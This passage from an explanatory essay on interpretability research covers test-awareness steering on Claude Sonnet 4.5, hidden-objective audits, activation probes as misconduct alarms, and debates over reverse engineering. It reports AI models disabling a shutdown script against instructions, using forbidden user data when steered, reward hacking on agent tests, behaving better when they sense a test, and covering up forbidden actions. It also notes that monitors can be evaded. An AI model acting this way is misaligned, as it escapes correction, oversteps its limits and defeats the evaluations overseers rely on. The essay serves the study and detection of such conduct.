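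By the 3/n rule, the 100 clean results suggest a failure rate below about 3 percent for the unmodified model on scenarios of this kind. The rate of 8 or 9 percent under steering doesn't contradict that bound, but it is a reason not to apply the bound to situations that the model treats as real. It doesn't provide a new bound for those situations.

The directions might also have mixed test awareness with another concept, such as an ethical one. Suppose the activations are (1, 1), where the first number represents "this is a test" and the second "this would be wrong". Removing only the first gives (0, 1), which leaves the ethical concept intact. But if the researchers had found the diagonal direction, (1, 1), removing it would give (0, 0), and the model might then misbehave even if test awareness didn't affect its behaviour. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it unlikely, since neither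 the paired prompts nor the texts that activate the features concern good or bad behaviour. The comparison with random directions doesn't test for this problem, because a random direction would seldom contain much of the ethical concept.

The audit also does not show that the model was trying to fool anyone. Anthropic found no evidence that it was deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, which is how *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its behaviour. Under steering, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own, so recognising a test may simply remind it of its ethical principles. Even this harmless explanation makes the tests less reliable, since real users will not provide the same reminder.

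The comparison with earlier models is more reassuring, though less so on some tests than others. With 100 scenarios, rates of 9 and 11 percent are too close to tell apart. But on research sabotage, the steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in a few percent of cases and the unsteered Sonnet 4 in more than 40 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the blog post *Claude Sonnet 4.5: System Card and Alignment*, adds that the model also improved on parts of the evaluation where it had too little context to know it was being tested. This is a good reason to doubt that test awareness explains the whole improvement, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement has other causes.

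The researchers repeated the steering in longer conversations run by another AI model. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter and had access to real user data marked "Do Not Use". Normally it left the data out. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, it used the data and wrote that it was breaking the rules. None of the steered versions behaved worse overall than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

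Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests, because even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough. The problem persisted in later models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though Anthropic had so far seen this have only modest effects on behaviour.

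### Looking for a planted objective

When researchers audit a real model, nobody can tell them afterwards whether they missed something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving a model a secret goal and asking other people to find it.

Researchers first trained the model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit, so it had apparently learned the general aim of pleasing reward models and not just specific habits.

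Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. This suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show how much reading activations helped, because the successful teams could also read the data the objective came from.

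In later work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders to produce written descriptions of a deliberately misaligned model's activations, and gave these to AI agents investigating the model. The agents did better than those without the descriptions and could succeed even without the model's training data. The researchers also used such descriptions in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model seemed to take a situation for a test but its output did not mention this.

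These exercises measure how often a search succeeds when there is something to find, which the Sonnet 4.5 audit could not measure. But three successes in four attempts don't imply a 75 percent detection rate for other models. Marks and colleagues planted a goal with a fairly simple description and a clear source in the training data. A goal that emerges by accident during ordinary training might have neither.

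### Probes as alarms

An audit takes place before release, but a probe can check a model's activations while people are using it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. In Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion weights, the residual stream has 5,120 numbers, so a probe on one layer needs 5,120 multiplications per token. That is about one six-millionth of what the model needs. Having a second large model read every transcript could take as much compute as running the first.

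The usefulness of such an alarm depends on how common bad conversations are, as well as on its accuracy. Suppose a probe catches 90 percent of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is bad, a million conversations will contain 100 bad ones. The probe will catch 90 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be correct. If half of all conversations are bad, about 99 percent of the alarms will be correct.

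One solution is to use a probe as a first filter and have a slower, more accurate system examine what it flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes are the lowest layer. The layers above are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond to the findings.

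Probes seem well suited to detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined three of the most capable open models on three common tests for AI agents. It found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs, including cases where a model copied a solution from memory after being told to work it out. When reward hacking is this common, false alarms would be a much smaller problem than they are when looking for rare misconduct.

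The researchers found a direction by comparing average activations on simple synthetic examples of code, and checked which ordinary texts lay furthest along it. One was about manufacturers who design computers for speed tests instead of normal use, and another was about an image-translation program that cheated by hiding information in its pictures. Neither closely resembles the coding examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents something more general than a style of code. The probes also caught cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests on other models would be valuable.

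The title's claim that models "know" when they are cheating is harder to support. These probes, like any others, show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. An alarm only has to be right often enough, so this limit matters mainly to anyone who wants to explain why the model cheated. Users and models can also sometimes evade such monitors, so a lack of alarms is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

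### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used the Sonnet 4.5 audit as its leading example when it announced its change of direction on December 1, 2025. The team was turning from reverse engineering to particular safety problems. It also wanted to use whatever method worked and to measure progress by proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger goal and can be tested on current models. One example is finding a hidden objective that someone else has planted in a model.

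One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 working on. The team judged many improvements by how accurately a dictionary reconstructed the activations, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful for any particular task. The researchers learned more from trying the dictionaries on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts, where the results were disappointing.

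The researchers also recommend trying simple methods first, and a case involving Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why. The model was solving a series of math problems on a computer that would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They found the cause and tested it without examining the model's activations.

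Written reasoning may not remain such a good guide. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason for a similar change that Anthropic's interpretability team announced on December 3, 2026. As models become more capable, they may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a model that writes at length may not describe what it did, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the 1.

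In 2025, the Gemini researchers could reasonably treat activations as a last resort. But if a model's text omits the step that led to an action, a tool that reads intermediate results, such as the Jacobian lens, may be the only way to find it. The tool may still miss the step. An imperfect reading is more valuable when there is no written record to compare it with, but it is also harder to check.

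Lindsey's team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misconduct that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. By the time it changed priorities, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. The team also continues its basic research on how models reason and generalise.

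### The dispute over full understanding

Defenders of reverse engineering want more than the partial tools offer. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, describes the hope that a model's "circuit diagram" would let people predict its behaviour in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. The Sonnet 4.5 tests could not provide predictions for new situations. If Cammarata is right that most units are readable, the two laboratories may have lowered their ambitions just as the task was becoming easier, though researchers would still have to explain how the units interact.

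Other critics dislike the reasoning behind the change more than the change itself. They argue that scientists often make their most important discoveries out of curiosity and can't say in advance how they will be used. Newton could hardly have justified his work on mechanics by its benefits over the next ten years. Nanda's team grants that this might be true of interpretability and thinks some of the field should work this way. But it replies that curiosity already attracts more researchers to such projects than their value warrants. This is a judgement about where one more researcher would be most useful, so it could be right even if a complete explanation would be far more valuable than any partial tool.

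Measuring progress by proxy tasks is also risky. The team describes a lie detector that gets a perfect score because the models in the benchmark write "I should lie now". It would fail on a model that deceives people without announcing it. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 could mislead in a similar way. If researchers selected directions by how much misconduct they caused, they would favour ones that also weaken the model's ethical concepts. The score would rise, but the researchers would learn less about test awareness. The team recommends continuing to ask how a proxy could differ from the real goal and replacing it when it does. Researchers can follow this sensible advice only if they notice the difference.

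Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. He argues that a network as large as a modern language model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Lillicrap and Kording had argued much the same about networks in general. Hendrycks would rather study how high-level concepts appear across a network than build up an explanation from its smallest parts. The audit fits this view quite well, since four of its directions came from pairs of sentences and did not require explaining any unit or circuit. But the other ten came from a dictionary, a product of the research he criticises, so the change of aims does not completely vindicate either side.

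Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, takes a middle position. He thinks researchers should be at least as ambitious about understanding networks as biologists are about understanding living things, because people built the networks. But if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, in the near term he would rely on large and varied teams of people and AI systems that try to make the model misbehave. He would invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to fail as the stakes rise.

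Potts's main example is the episode when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, traced it by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a direction in the activations. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no example of interpretability playing a meaningful part in a safety success.

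The Sonnet 4.5 audit, published the following month, is a reasonable candidate. It also supports Potts's advice to begin with testing, because the researchers first noticed the problem in what the model wrote. They then used steering to get evidence that the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour, which they could not have learned by counting how often it mentioned a test. Potts expected interpretability to become important when behavioural tests started to fail, and some were already failing.

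### Finding a problem and ruling one out

How much of a network researchers need to explain depends on what they want to do. They need only one informative reading to find a problem. The features for fake content pointed Anthropic toward test awareness, and the features missing from the dictionary didn't matter for this purpose. To test a hypothesis, researchers need a way to change the relevant variable and a control for the side effects of changing it. An alarm can work without any explanation of the network, but its operators have to know its error rates on the kind of traffic it will monitor.

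Tracing a cause is harder, because researchers have to show that a part affected the behaviour on a particular occasion, not just that it can. They can sometimes do this without a full explanation. Some developers train models to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that the models answer fewer questions about it correctly. Shone and Dunlap examined the units of publicly available models trained this way. Most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, though someone who looked only at the lower scores could easily have concluded that it was gone.

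If the researchers had found no trace of the knowledge, it could still have been in units they had not connected with the subject, or in a combination of units that only an unusual prompt activates. To certify that a model will never do something, researchers would have to rule out every mechanism for it on every possible input, including mechanisms in the parts they have not explained. A formal proof can do this without explaining the mechanisms, as the ACAS Xu proofs did, but only if someone can define the behaviour mathematically.

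When Anthropic's researchers searched Sonnet 4.5 for deception, they found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed during training. They warned that this did not settle the question, because their dictionary of features covered only one layer and their comparison would have missed any feature that was just as active in the early snapshot as in the later one.
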